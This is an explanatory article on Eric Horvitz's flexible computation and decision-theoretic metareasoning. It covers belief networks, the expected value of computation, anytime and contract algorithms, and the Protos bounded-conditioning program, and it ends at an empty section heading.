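# Eric Horvitz on flexible computation and reasoning under resource constraints

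## What problem was Horvitz trying to solve?

Flexible computation is an approach to building reasoning programs that may have to act before they have finished computing. Eric Horvitz developed it in the late 1980s as a doctoral student at Stanford University. Such a program uses procedures whose results improve gradually, so that stopping early still yields something useful, and it accounts for the drawbacks of taking longer. It uses decision theory, the formal theory of choice under uncertainty, to choose which procedure to run, how long to run it, and when to stop and act. Most of Horvitz's examples come from emergency medicine, where a perfect answer can arrive too late to help the patient.

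### Expected utility

Decision theory combines probabilities with utilities, which are numbers that represent how good each outcome would be. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of consistency conditions will act as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers a to b, and b to c, also prefers a to c.

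Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, describe a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure (call this H), and the decision is whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator (A). If she is in failure and goes untreated, she faces a high risk of cardiac arrest. If she is not in failure, a needless ventilator may be hard to wean her from, and she risks a long hospital stay and pneumonia. There are four outcomes, and the expected utilities of treating and of not treating are:

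u(A) = p(H) · u(A, H) + p(not H) · u(A, not H)

u(not A) = p(H) · u(not A, H) + p(not H) · u(not A, not H)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the utilities on a scale from 0 to 100 are these:

| | Respiratory failure | No respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 70 | 60 |
| No ventilator | 10 | 100 |

At a 30% probability of failure, treating has an expected utility of 63 and waiting has 73, so the doctor should wait. At 50%, the figures are 65 and 55, so the doctor should use the ventilator. The two are equal at 40%, which is the decision threshold, p*. Once the doctor has settled the utilities, they only need to judge whether the patient's probability of failure is above or below p*.

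### Belief networks and the cost of exact answers

To answer that question, a program must compute p(H) from the patient's symptoms and test results, and this is the difficult step. Horvitz and many colleagues stored medical knowledge in belief networks. A belief network is a graph in which each node stands for an uncertain proposition and each arrow for a direct probabilistic dependency. Horvitz's doctoral dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990), gives a small example with three nodes. Coronary artery disease and gastric ulcer each have an arrow to chest pain. An expert supplies a probability for each disease and a table of probabilities for chest pain under every combination of the two. The lack of an arrow between the diseases also represents knowledge, because it means that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other when nothing is yet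 known about the pain.

Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

p(disease, ulcer, pain) = p(disease) · p(ulcer) · p(pain | disease, ulcer)

Thirty yes-or-no propositions have more than a billion possible combinations, but if no node has more than three arrows coming in, storing 240 numbers is enough to specify the probability of every combination.

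The obvious way to compute an answer from the network is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit the evidence, but the work grows exponentially with the number of propositions. Better methods save work by using the missing arrows. In 1983, Jin Kim and Judea Pearl found an algorithm for networks in which at most one path connects any two nodes, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. Medical networks usually have several paths between the same nodes, and no algorithm that fast was available for them.

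In 1987 Gregory Cooper, a colleague of Horvitz at Stanford, proved that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the proof works by encoding satisfiability as a belief network. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a given formula true. The network has a coin flip for each variable and a chain of nodes that evaluates the formula, so the last node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when such an assignment exists. A fast method for exact inference in every belief network would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly, and through it every problem in the class NP, which includes thousands of scheduling, routing and design problems for which no one has found a fast method despite decades of work.

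This means that nobody should expect an exact algorithm that stays fast on all networks. Horvitz and colleagues took the result to mean that worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each added proposition doubles the work, and a network of 20 propositions takes one second, a network of 40 takes about twelve days. Many networks are much easier, but with an unfamiliar patient the difficulty may not be known in advance, and the patient is getting worse while the program runs. Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*, report that researchers responded to the result by turning from exact algorithms toward approximation, heuristics and the study of average cases.

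### The dispute over probability in AI

Cooper's proof confirmed what many AI researchers had long assumed. In the 1960s and early 1970s, several teams built programs that used probabilities to diagnose heart disease, abdominal pain and kidney failure, and within these narrow fields the programs did about as well as experts. To keep the arithmetic manageable, the teams assumed that a patient had only one disease and that the symptoms were independent of each other once the disease was known. Neither assumption holds for real patients. When researchers tried to cover more of medicine, the number of probabilities they needed seemed to grow unmanageably large. Some also complained that numerical inference was nothing like a doctor's reasoning and would be hard to explain to doctors. G. Anthony Gorry, who had built some of the early systems, conceded in 1973 that nobody could characterize experts'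 informal methods precisely, but held that "these methods can accommodate the greater complexity of real clinical situations".

So the field turned to heuristics, rules of thumb without a guarantee. The best-known medical example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised on treating infections. It used if-then rules, each with a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the evidence supported or undermined a conclusion. Combining certainty factors took almost no computation. Two rules with factors of 0.6 and 0.5 in favor of the same conclusion gave 0.8. But if both rules depend on the same underlying fact, the program counts it twice. Heckerman in 1986, and Heckerman and Horvitz in 1987, analyzed such schemes and found that the schemes imposed independence assumptions at least as restrictive as those of the simple probabilistic programs they had replaced. Horvitz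 writes in the dissertation that leaving probability theory had only made the assumptions harder to see.

The turn to heuristics drew on a more general argument by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI. Simon wrote in 1955 that the task was to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behavior that real organisms have the information and computing capacity for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes this passage as the core of his proposal. His alternative was satisficing, which means searching until a good enough option turns up and taking it without checking whether a better one exists. The other main tradition in AI relied on logic, which did not help with the problem of limited time. A logical system can certify that an inference is sound, but Doyle (1992) points out in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* that it has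 no measure of whether the inference is worth making.

Horvitz accepted that a complete decision-theoretic analysis can take too long, but rejected the conclusion that decision theory should therefore be abandoned. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a 1987 workshop paper, sets aside the argument over how many problems decision theory could handle and starts from cases where a complete analysis is plainly infeasible. If delay reduces the value of acting, the calculation should include that loss, and choosing how to reason becomes another decision under uncertainty. A program can compare the expected utility of a full analysis, an approximation and a quick rule, taking into account the time each requires, and choose the best.

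Under this accounting, a heuristic can be the rational choice. In an emergency, for example, a rule that triggers an immediate response might often be wrong, but a full analysis, though right more often, might miss the deadline. A consistent decision theorist uses the rule if the losses from its errors are small compared with the losses from acting too late. With more time, the full analysis may be the better choice. Scarce resources, in Horvitz's words, "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics". Horvitz also distinguished approximations from heuristics in an unusual way. He called a method an approximation if its margin of error is known and a heuristic if its performance is uncertain, so studying a heuristic closely enough can turn it into an approximation.

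Horvitz and Simon thus agree that a limited reasoner should often stop short of the best answer, but they differ over how to determine what is good enough. A satisficer needs a standard, and one that suits a routine consultation will be too high for a patient who cannot breathe and perhaps too low for an operation planned weeks ahead. Horvitz wanted to derive the stopping point from the stakes and urgency of each case, and thought that simple satisficing methods could lose a great deal when the stakes were high. His approach requires much more information, because the reasoner must know how quickly each method improves its answer and how quickly delay does harm. Working out the stopping point also takes time, so Simon's objection can apply to that computation too.

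Horvitz did not claim that decision theory covers everything. The axioms of probability and utility keep beliefs and preferences consistent, but they don't specify which diseases and symptoms to include in the model or how much detail to give them. Experts and engineers still have to make those choices before a program can solve the problem.

### Precursors

The idea that a rational reasoner should account for the effort of reasoning is older than AI's dispute over probability. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced it in *Rational Decisions*, a 1952 paper based on a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society the year before. Good's type I rationality is consistency with the axioms of decision theory, however much effort that requires. Type II rationality also takes into account the time and effort spent on reasoning. A type II reasoner might therefore guess rather than let the patient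 suffocate while it finished the belief-network calculation, as a type I reasoner would.

In 1968 Good applied the idea to computer chess. A chess program can nearly always examine another line of play or look one move deeper, but its clock is running, so it has to determine when more search is worth the time. Horvitz and colleagues credit this work with introducing decision-theoretic control of reasoning to hard problems in machine intelligence.

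James Matheson came to the same question from decision analysis, the profession that applies decision theory to clients' problems. In a 1968 paper, he asked what further analysis of a bidding problem would be worth to the person making the bid. Extra analysis is valuable only to the extent that it might improve the decision, and it can cost more than the improvement is worth. Later decision analysts used a quick preliminary study to judge whether a full one was worthwhile. They were concerned with human analysts who had days or weeks to spare, whereas Horvitz wanted a program to make this judgment about its own calculations while they were running.

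The original 1987 paper barely covers this history, citing Good and Simon together in a single sentence on earlier work. In a later revision of *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz added a paragraph that describes Good's two types, discusses Matheson, and places the research "in the spirit of Good".

### The value of unfinished work

A program can choose between more and less computing only if less computing still gives it a useful result. Horvitz thought that computer science had neglected such partial results. Complexity theorists measured the time an algorithm needs to run to completion, a habit Horvitz traced to the simplifying assumption that an algorithm's work is worthless unless it finds the solution. Yet a half-sorted file can be useful to someone looking for a record near the top. In the ventilator example, a program that has narrowed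 p(H) to between 60% and 90% has not solved its problem in the complexity theorist's sense, but the doctor already knows what to do because the whole range is above the 40% threshold. Horvitz noted that Cooper's proof assumed that the user needs an exact probability.

The complaint is too strong as a description of the whole field, because computer scientists had been studying approximation algorithms with guaranteed error bounds since the 1970s. It is fairer about how they treated interrupted runs, because these algorithms also generally have to finish before their guarantees apply.

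Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating a probability in an arbitrary belief network to within a fixed margin is NP-hard, so approximation is not a general way around Cooper's theorem. Huggins describes their more encouraging 1997 result, a fast randomized method for networks in which conditional probabilities do not vary too sharply with the values of the parent nodes. Horvitz's proposal requires partial results that are, on average, worth the time they take, and some knowledge of how good they are likely to be. The 1993 result does not rule this out, because the proposal does not depend on a guaranteed level of accuracy.

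### Chronology of the papers

Horvitz worked the theory out over about five years, beginning with a Stanford technical report of March 1986, *Reasoning about Inference Tradeoffs in a World of Bounded Resources*. The paper on beliefs and actions, presented in July 1987 at the Third Workshop on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in Seattle, separated the value of a result from the resources used to compute it. It also used the term "bounded optimality" for doing as well as possible within limits on computing. *Reasoning Under Varying and Uncertain Resource Constraints* (1988), presented at AAAI-88 in Minneapolis, concentrated on partial results that can be good or bad in several respects. The 1989 paper with Cooper and Heckerman, presented that August at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Detroit, defined the expected value of computation and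 applied it to medical decisions. The dissertation of December 1990 is the fullest account, and includes the design and testing of Protos, a program that applied the theory.

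## How does flexible computation decide how long to think?

A flexible program keeps computing while the expected improvement in its answer from the next stretch of work outweighs the harm from the delay. To compare the two, it has to measure the value of an unfinished answer and the harm from delay on the same scale.

### The value of a computation

In the dissertation, Horvitz uses "strategy" for any procedure that solves a problem. The object-level value, u_o, is how good a result is for the decision at hand, ignoring what it cost to compute. The inference-related cost, u_i, is what the user loses by computing, chiefly through delay. When the two are separable, the comprehensive value is the difference between them:

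u_c = u_o − u_i

The expected value of computation, or EVC, is the expected change in comprehensive value from computing for a further stretch of time. If the time spent goes from r to r′, and the partial result improves from π to π′, then:

EVC = [u_o(π′) − u_o(π)] − [u_i(r′) − u_i(r)]

Suppose ten more seconds would raise the object-level value from 0.60 to 0.70 and the cost of delay from 0.05 to 0.08. The expected value of computation (EVC) is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07, so the program should continue. If a patient is deteriorating and the same ten seconds would raise the cost of delay by 0.15, the EVC is −0.05, and the program should act on the answer it has.

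A program can rarely predict which result it will reach. Horvitz therefore replaces u_o(π′) with an average over the possible results, weighting each by its probability given the strategy, the problem and the time allowed. These probabilities can come from trial runs on many sample problems, from theory, or from the judgment of an engineer who knows the algorithm well. The program finds the best running time for each strategy, compares the strategies at those times, and picks the one with the highest EVC. If none has a positive EVC, it acts immediately.

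The subtraction is a simplifying assumption. In the original 1987 paper, Horvitz writes V_o, V_i and V_c for the three quantities and requires only that some function combine the first two into the third. If delay removed a fixed share of a treatment's benefit, for example, the right operation would be multiplication. The paper also counts drawbacks of inference other than delay, such as reasoning behind a recommendation that a doctor can't follow.

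### What makes a strategy flexible

Horvitz wanted strategies to have three properties. Continuity means that a small change in computing time makes only a small change in the value of the result. Monotonic improvement means that more time makes the result better. Convergence means that the strategy reaches the best answer if it has enough time. A strategy with all three gives some benefit for any amount of computing time, however small, which Horvitz describes as a kind of economic "fairness". A conventional algorithm, by contrast, gives no result until it has finished running.

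Computers work in discrete steps, so perfect continuity is impossible, and Horvitz accepts jumps of limited size. Many useful strategies also improve only over part of their run or level off before they reach the best answer.

Flexibility can also slow a program down, because keeping a usable answer ready takes work that could otherwise go into finishing. In the revised version of the 1987 paper, Horvitz warns that continuous, monotonic strategies usually take longer to solve a problem completely. The all-or-nothing method can be the better choice when there is sure to be enough time to finish.

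### Urgency and deadlines

Whether the overhead is worthwhile depends on the kind of time pressure. Horvitz calls it urgency when the loss from delay grows as time passes, as it does for a patient who is short of oxygen. With a deadline, waiting does no harm until a particular moment, when the program must return whatever result it has. The two can combine, as when a patient is getting worse every minute before surgery at a fixed time, or is stable now but may start to decline later. If the deadline is uncertain, the program needs a probability distribution over when it will fall.

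Partial results are most useful when the deadline is uncertain. Take a strategy that produces nothing until it finishes, and modify it so that it also produces an intermediate result along the way. If nothing else changes, the modification matters only when the deadline falls after the intermediate result and before the final one. The gain in expected utility is therefore:

p(deadline falls between the two) × [u_o(intermediate result) − u_o(starting state)]

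Suppose a method takes 60 seconds to produce an answer worth 1, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 100 seconds. The method finishes in time with probability 0.4, so its expected value is 0.40. If it also produces an answer worth 0.5 after 30 seconds, the 0.3 chance that the deadline falls between 30 and 60 seconds adds 0.15, bringing the total to 0.55. Overhead reduces this gain. If producing the early answer delays the final one to 70 seconds, the expected value drops to 0.50, and if the delay is to 90 seconds, it falls back to 0.40. The same argument applies to every gap between two results, so without overhead, adding intermediate results never lowers the expected value.

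### A worked example

The dissertation illustrates the stopping rule with a strategy that improves quickly at first and then more slowly, while the cost of delay rises at a steady rate:

u_o = 1 − e^(−kr)

u_i = Cr

Here r is the computing time in seconds, k is the speed of improvement and C is the cost of each second of delay. The program should stop when the next instant of computing adds exactly as much value as it costs, which happens when k·e^(−kr) = C. Solving for r gives the best stopping time:

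r* = ln(k/C) / k

This holds when C is less than k. Otherwise, even the first instant of computing isn't worthwhile, and the program should act at once.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. With k = 0.1 and C = 0.01, the program should stop after 23.0 seconds:

| Seconds of computing | Object-level value | Cost of delay | Comprehensive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
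| 10 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 23 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

After a minute the answer is almost perfect, but stopping at ten seconds with a much rougher answer would have been better. If the situation becomes more urgent and C rises to 0.05, the best stopping time falls to 6.9 seconds and the comprehensive value to 0.15.

A program that can choose between strategies may also need to switch between them. Suppose a second strategy has u_o = 0.6(1 − e^(−0.5r)). Its answer improves much faster at first but is never worth more than 0.6.

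| Cost of delay per second | Slow, thorough strategy | Quick, limited strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.67, stopping at 23.0 s | 0.51, stopping at 6.8 s |
| 0.05 | 0.15, stopping at 6.9 s | 0.32, stopping at 3.6 s |

The quick strategy becomes better than the thorough one when the penalty for delay reaches about 0.023 per second. An uncertain deadline can have the same effect, even at the earlier penalty of 0.01 per second. If there is an even chance that the program must answer after only three seconds, the thorough strategy has an expected value of 0.45 and the quick one 0.47. The planned stopping times stay the same, because the program loses nothing by planning to run longer and returning its partial result if the deadline comes first.

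Horvitz had already made this argument in the 1987 paper with hand-drawn curves for a patient in intensive care. A program must estimate the probability of a dangerous condition from the patient's symptoms. One curve shows the precision of the estimate rising with time, and another shows the value of that precision for the decision. A third shows a discount factor that falls from one toward zero as the patient waits. The value multiplied by the discount factor rises to a peak and then falls, and the program should stop computing at the peak.

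The paper then adds a second method that gains precision faster at the start but more slowly in the long run. In the original version, the slower starter is stochastic simulation, which estimates a probability by random sampling, and the faster starter begins with the dependencies that experts consider most important. In the revised version, the slower starter computes upper and lower bounds on the probability, and simulation is the faster starter. While the patient is fairly stable, the slower starter's curve has the higher peak. If the patient's oxygen becomes critically low, the discount steepens and the faster starter becomes the better choice. If blood pressure collapses, the best choice may be a stored default rule, which is available almost at once but never improves. Horvitz drew the curves to illustrate how the parts of the analysis fit together, not to record the performance of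 a working system.

### The sorting experiments

Horvitz used sorting to study real algorithms. He introduced the experiments in the AAAI-88 paper and described them in detail in his dissertation. His program, Protos/Algo, shuffled a file, ran a sorting algorithm on it, and tracked the state of the file as the algorithm worked.

How useful a half-sorted file is depends on what the user needs from it. One of Horvitz's examples is a librarian with a list of people with overdue books. If the librarian wants to contact the worst offenders first, they mainly need one end of the list to be in its final order. Horvitz called this low-end or high-end completeness. Someone who only needs to know roughly where each name belongs will care more about disarray, the average distance between where records are and where they should end up. Horvitz also measured the greatest distance any record might still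 have to move, and partial order, the proportion of the file in which the sorting keys rise from one position to the next. Each measure ran from 0 to 1, with 1 for a fully sorted file.

Algorithms improve these measures at different rates. Selectionsort repeatedly moves the lowest remaining record into the next place, so it completes the low end early while the rest stays out of order. Shellsort compares distant records first and neighbors last, which gives the whole file a rough order before many records are exactly in place. On files of 100 records, Horvitz found that shellsort reduced disarray smoothly and that selectionsort was good at completing the low end.

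Horvitz then combined the measures into a single object-level value. With a weight of 0.7 on low-end completeness and 0.3 on disarray, selectionsort and shellsort were about equal at first, and shellsort pulled ahead after about 400 computation steps. With equal weights, selectionsort led at first, but shellsort overtook it and finished first. A user who weights the measures equally and has a deadline before shellsort takes the lead is therefore better off with selectionsort, although it is the slower algorithm.

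The reported weights are puzzling because selectionsort is strong on low-end completeness but does better when that counts for less. Since the value is a weighted sum, one would expect the opposite, so Horvitz may have switched the labels on the two graphs. Either way, the example shows that the best algorithm can depend on what the user wants from a partly sorted file.

Heapsort finished before both, but Horvitz treated its output as worthless until it finished, so shellsort was the better choice if an early deadline was likely. Whether a partial heapsort is worthless depends partly on how one interprets it. The usual form of heapsort repeatedly moves the largest remaining record to the end of the file, so stopping it midway leaves the high end complete, which Horvitz thought a user might value. Caizergues, Durand and Mathieu (2024), in *Anytime Sorting Algorithms*, show how to estimate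 the final order partway through any sorting algorithm that works by comparing pairs. They record the comparisons made so far and score each item by how many others it is already known to rank above or below.

Caizergues and colleagues measure error with Spearman's footrule, the total distance of all items from their correct positions, which is Horvitz's disarray before averaging. In their simulations, the order in which an algorithm makes its comparisons strongly affects the quality of its intermediate estimates. Mergesort normally finishes merging one pair of sorted lists before it starts on the next. Their variant, multizip sort, makes exactly the same comparisons but alternates between the pairs. It usually gives a better estimate when interrupted, though extracting that estimate takes extra computation. Another of their algorithms, Corsort, had the best intermediate estimates but needed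 far more computation to choose its comparisons. That can be worthwhile when each comparison takes a lot of work, for instance when a person has to judge which of two translations is better.

Horvitz offered sorting as a teaching example. Computers already sort quickly, so the practical gains from stopping early would often be small. The graphs compare algorithms after they have run, and predicting the best one for a new file would require knowing how each performs on files of different sizes and initial orders. Horvitz left that prediction to later work, along with passing a file from one algorithm to another, such as using selectionsort to complete the low end and then shellsort to order the rest.

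### Anytime algorithms

Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy of Brown University published similar ideas in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, which appeared at the same 1988 conference as Horvitz's sorting experiments. They coined "anytime algorithm" for an algorithm that gives an answer whenever it is interrupted, and better answers the longer it runs. They also wanted to be able to suspend and resume it with almost no overhead. They called the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of time its "performance profile", and this term also became standard. Horvitz's term was "flexible computation", but "anytime algorithm" is now much more common.

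Both approaches use performance profiles to maximize expected utility. The u_o curves in the worked example are performance profiles that measure quality directly in units of value. Dean and Boddy focused on dividing time among several problems with different deadlines, which they called deliberation scheduling. Suppose a program must decide about patient A in 10 seconds and patient B in 20, and both decisions improve at the rate of the thorough strategy above. The last 10 seconds can only help B, so A should get all of the first 10. But if B's decision matters three times as much, the best division is about 4.5 seconds for A and 15.5 for B.

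Horvitz paid more attention to single urgent decisions and to why a partial result is valuable to the person using it. A performance profile usually reduces quality to one number, but the librarians in Horvitz's example could reasonably disagree about the quality of the same unfinished file. Horvitz also emphasized using the current partial result to decide whether to continue. The average profile might suggest computing for 20 seconds, but if the program settles the question after five, there is no reason to continue.

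### Interruptible and contract algorithms

Some algorithms that trade time for quality can't be stopped at an arbitrary moment. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished interruptible algorithms, which can be stopped at any time, from contract algorithms, which must know their running time before they start. A planner that sets the depth of its search to fill exactly 30 seconds is a contract algorithm. It will produce a better plan if it is given 60 seconds at the start, but if someone stops it early, it may have no plan to return. Contract algorithms are typically much easier to design and maintain, according to *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018), so a way to make them interruptible is useful.

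Russell and Zilberstein did this by running the contract algorithm repeatedly and doubling its time on each run. Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds finish after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds. When interrupted, the program returns the answer from the longest run it has finished. The worst time to interrupt it is just before a run ends. Just before 31 seconds, for example, it has only the result of the 8-second run, although with advance notice it could have spent nearly all 31 seconds on one run. That run would have been almost 3.9 times as long, and this ratio approaches four as the runs get longer. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) states the guarantee that at any time t the program has completed a run of at least t/4.

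Doubling the length of each run is best for a single processor. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the worst-case ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4.5 for b = 1.5, 4 for b = 2 and 4.5 for b = 3. Zilberstein and colleagues later proved that no other kind of schedule can achieve a ratio below 4. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that the guarantee requires a minimum time before the first interruption, because no schedule can have an answer ready arbitrarily early.

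The factor of four applies to computing time, and the loss in value depends on the performance profile. In the worked example, cutting the thorough strategy's time from 40 seconds to 10 reduces its object-level value from 0.98 to 0.63, but cutting the time from 80 seconds to 20 reduces the value only from almost 1 to 0.86.

The doubling schedule requires no information about when the interruption will come, whereas Horvitz's calculations use a probability distribution over deadlines. Researchers have since added predictions to contract scheduling, including some in the form of probability distributions. One simple method is to keep doubling but adjust the length of the first run so that a long run finishes just before the predicted deadline. If the prediction is right, the program has the result of a run about half as long as the total time available. The factor of four still holds if the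 prediction is wrong.

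## Can a machine afford to work out whether to keep thinking?

Calculating the EVC is itself a computation, and the patient keeps deteriorating while the program does it. This is metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop. A program that spends nine of its ten seconds on metareasoning has one second left to reason about the patient. Metareasoning could also lead to an infinite regress. Horvitz asks in the dissertation, "If control is so valuable, why not control the controller itself?"

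### Charging for metareasoning

Horvitz replies to the first objection by including the cost of metareasoning in the calculation. If the program will spend r more seconds in total, and metareasoning takes r_M of them, only r − r_M seconds go into improving the result, but the patient waits for all r:

EVC_M = expected u_o after r − r_M seconds of work − current u_o − cost of r seconds of delay

In the earlier example, the thorough strategy had a comprehensive value of 0.67 when each second of delay subtracted 0.01. Two seconds of metareasoning lower that to 0.65, a small loss in exchange for knowing when to stop. When each second subtracts 0.05, the same two seconds lower the value from 0.15 to 0.05, and a fixed rule might do better.

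Metareasoning therefore has to take little computation, and Horvitz suggests two ways to achieve this. One is to look only one step ahead. The program estimates the value of a little more computing, assuming it will act immediately afterward, and repeats the estimate after each step. This is much easier than comparing every possible sequence of computations, and each estimate can use the latest partial result. However, every check takes time, including the last one, whose only effect is to make the program stop. The other way is to do the analysis in advance. An engineer works out which strategy suits each class of problem and gives the program simple rules based on a few visible features. The rules take almost no time to apply, but they fit individual cases less well.

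Neither shortcut guarantees the best use of time, but it is reasonable to settle for less because finding the best use can be computationally hard. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved hardness results for three basic forms of metareasoning. One of these, dividing time among anytime algorithms working on different problems, is NP-complete. Exact inference in belief networks is also NP-hard.

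### The regress

Horvitz thought the regress argument depended on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the control problem must be as hard as the problem it controls. But a controller for a medical program doesn't need to reproduce the medical reasoning. It can estimate something simpler, for example how much the next ten seconds of computation will narrow a probability. The second assumption is that small errors in control lead to large losses. In Horvitz's models they generally did not, so another level of control would have had little to correct. He compared the levels to an infinite series whose sum is nearly complete after a few terms.

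He concedes that the best design for some agents might have very many levels, or even infinitely many. A program with only one level of metareasoning still relies on a judgment about the level above, namely its designer's belief that the metareasoning is worth the resources it uses. The reply shows how to build a useful program without first answering every question about control, but it doesn't prove that the program controls itself optimally.

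### Dividing time between planning and solving

Spending a large share of the time on metareasoning is sometimes worthwhile. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) studied how to divide time between planning a solution and carrying it out. They used mathematical models, not experiments, and included a constant overhead for working out the division itself.

Suppose a program has ten seconds for planning and solving a problem, and its result after r seconds of solving is worth 1 − e^(−kr). The rate k is 0.1 without planning and rises by 0.025 with each second of planning.

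| Seconds planning | Seconds solving | Value of result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.45 |

With a ten-second deadline, three seconds of planning is best. With a 20-second deadline, the best amount rises to eight seconds, and with four seconds or less the program shouldn't plan at all. If the ten-second program takes one second to find the best division between planning and solving, the value is 0.65, which is still better than solving at once. If it takes two seconds, the value falls to 0.59, which is worse than solving at once.

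### Bounded conditioning

Horvitz tested one-step metareasoning in Protos, a program that advises on urgent medical decisions. Protos needs a method of estimating probabilities that gives useful partial results and, preferably, makes progress that is easy to predict. In *Bounded Conditioning*, Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper (1989) developed one from an exact method by Judea Pearl.

Pearl's method breaks the loops that make belief networks hard to solve by fixing the value of at least one node on each loop. The fast algorithm for loop-free networks can then solve what remains. The program does this for every combination of values of the fixed nodes and averages the answers, weighting each by the probability of its combination. Fixing ten yes-or-no nodes creates 1,024 subproblems, and each additional one doubles the number.

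Bounded conditioning solves the most probable combinations first and keeps track of what the rest could contribute. An unsolved subproblem with a weight of 0.1 can add anything from 0 to 0.1 to the final probability. Suppose there are four subproblems:

| Subproblem | Weight | Its answer | Lower bound so far | Upper bound so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
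| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If this is the probability of respiratory failure in the ventilator example, where the threshold was 40%, the program can recommend the ventilator after one subproblem. The gap between the bounds equals the total weight of the unsolved subproblems. Once the program has the weights, it can calculate exactly how much the next subproblem will narrow the bounds, though not where the new bounds will fall. Estimating the EVC therefore takes little computation.

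The method works best when a few combinations are much more probable than the others. If they are all equally probable, halving the gap takes half the work. Fourteen independent yes-or-no nodes, each with an 80% chance of taking one of its values, produce 16,384 subproblems, but solving fewer than 200 of them halves the gap.

Horvitz and colleagues tried the method on ALARM, a 37-node network for intensive care. In a typical run, the gap halved about every 36 seconds, reaching roughly 0.25 after 72. The 17 MHz computer took about 12 seconds per subproblem, so solving all 144 for an exact answer would have taken nearly half an hour.

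These figures are for one new observation at a time. Each observation changes the weights, and the program must update all of them before it can order the subproblems. If another observation arrives before it has finished processing the previous one, it has only bounds on some of the weights. Horvitz and colleagues tested this with four observations, moving to the next after 40 of 108 subproblems. Horvitz reports that the narrowest gap the program could reach grew with each observation.

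### The decision threshold

How narrow the bounds need to be depends on the decision threshold, p*. To find it, set the expected utilities of the two actions equal and solve for the probability:

p* = loss from treating needlessly / (loss from treating needlessly + loss from failing to treat)

Each loss is the difference in value between the right and the wrong action for that condition. In the ventilator example, losses of 40 and 60 give the threshold of 40%.

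In Horvitz's main test with ALARM, a patient suddenly has very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. A physician has narrowed the cause to left-ventricular failure, in which the heart's main pumping chamber is too weak, or hypovolemia, in which there is too little blood. The treatments conflict, because heart failure calls for removing fluid and hypovolemia for adding it, and the wrong choice can kill the patient. The utilities before any delay are:

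| | Left-ventricular failure | Hypovolemia |
|---|---|---|
| Treat for left-ventricular failure | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Treat for hypovolemia | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Wrongly treating for heart failure loses 0.60, and wrongly treating for hypovolemia loses 0.15. The threshold is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80, so the physician should treat for heart failure only if its probability is above 80%.

The threshold rises while the program computes. In this model, the value of correctly treating heart failure decays ten times as fast as the value of correctly treating hypovolemia, so waiting leaves less to gain from treating heart failure.

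### How Protos decides when to stop

Before each subproblem, Protos estimates whether solving it is worth the delay. It treats every probability between the current bounds as equally likely, and uses the midpoint if it has to act. The width of the next bounds is known in advance, so Protos finds the best action at the new midpoint for each place they could fall within the current ones, and averages the results. It compares this average, allowing for delay, with the value of acting now. Horvitz acknowledges that the assumptions about the current and future bounds aren't quite consistent with each other, but they lead to a short formula that takes little time to evaluate.

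With the same ventilator utilities and bounds of 20% and 80%, the midpoint is 50%, so Protos would use the ventilator. If the next subproblem has a weight of 0.4, solving it will leave the bounds 20 percentage points apart, with a midpoint anywhere from 30% to 70%. The new midpoint has a one-in-four chance of falling below the 40% threshold, in which case changing the decision gains 5 points of utility on average. Solving the subproblem is therefore worth 1.25 points before subtracting the utility lost to delay. If the delay would lose more than that, Protos acts without solving it.

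If the next subproblem has a weight of only 0.15, the new midpoint must lie between 42.5% and 57.5%, so it can't cross the threshold and the subproblem appears worthless. But two such subproblems could bring the midpoint down to 35%, and together they are worth about 0.4 points. Horvitz therefore had Protos check further ahead when the next subproblem isn't worthwhile. It calculates the combined value of the next two, then three, up to a set number, and continues if any of these values is positive.

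Protos also runs a quick check before the main one. Because updating the weights takes time, the program uses the average rate of progress in past cases to judge whether any analysis is likely to be worthwhile. If not, it acts at once on its current belief. This second level of control is quick enough to use even in an emergency.

### The test cases

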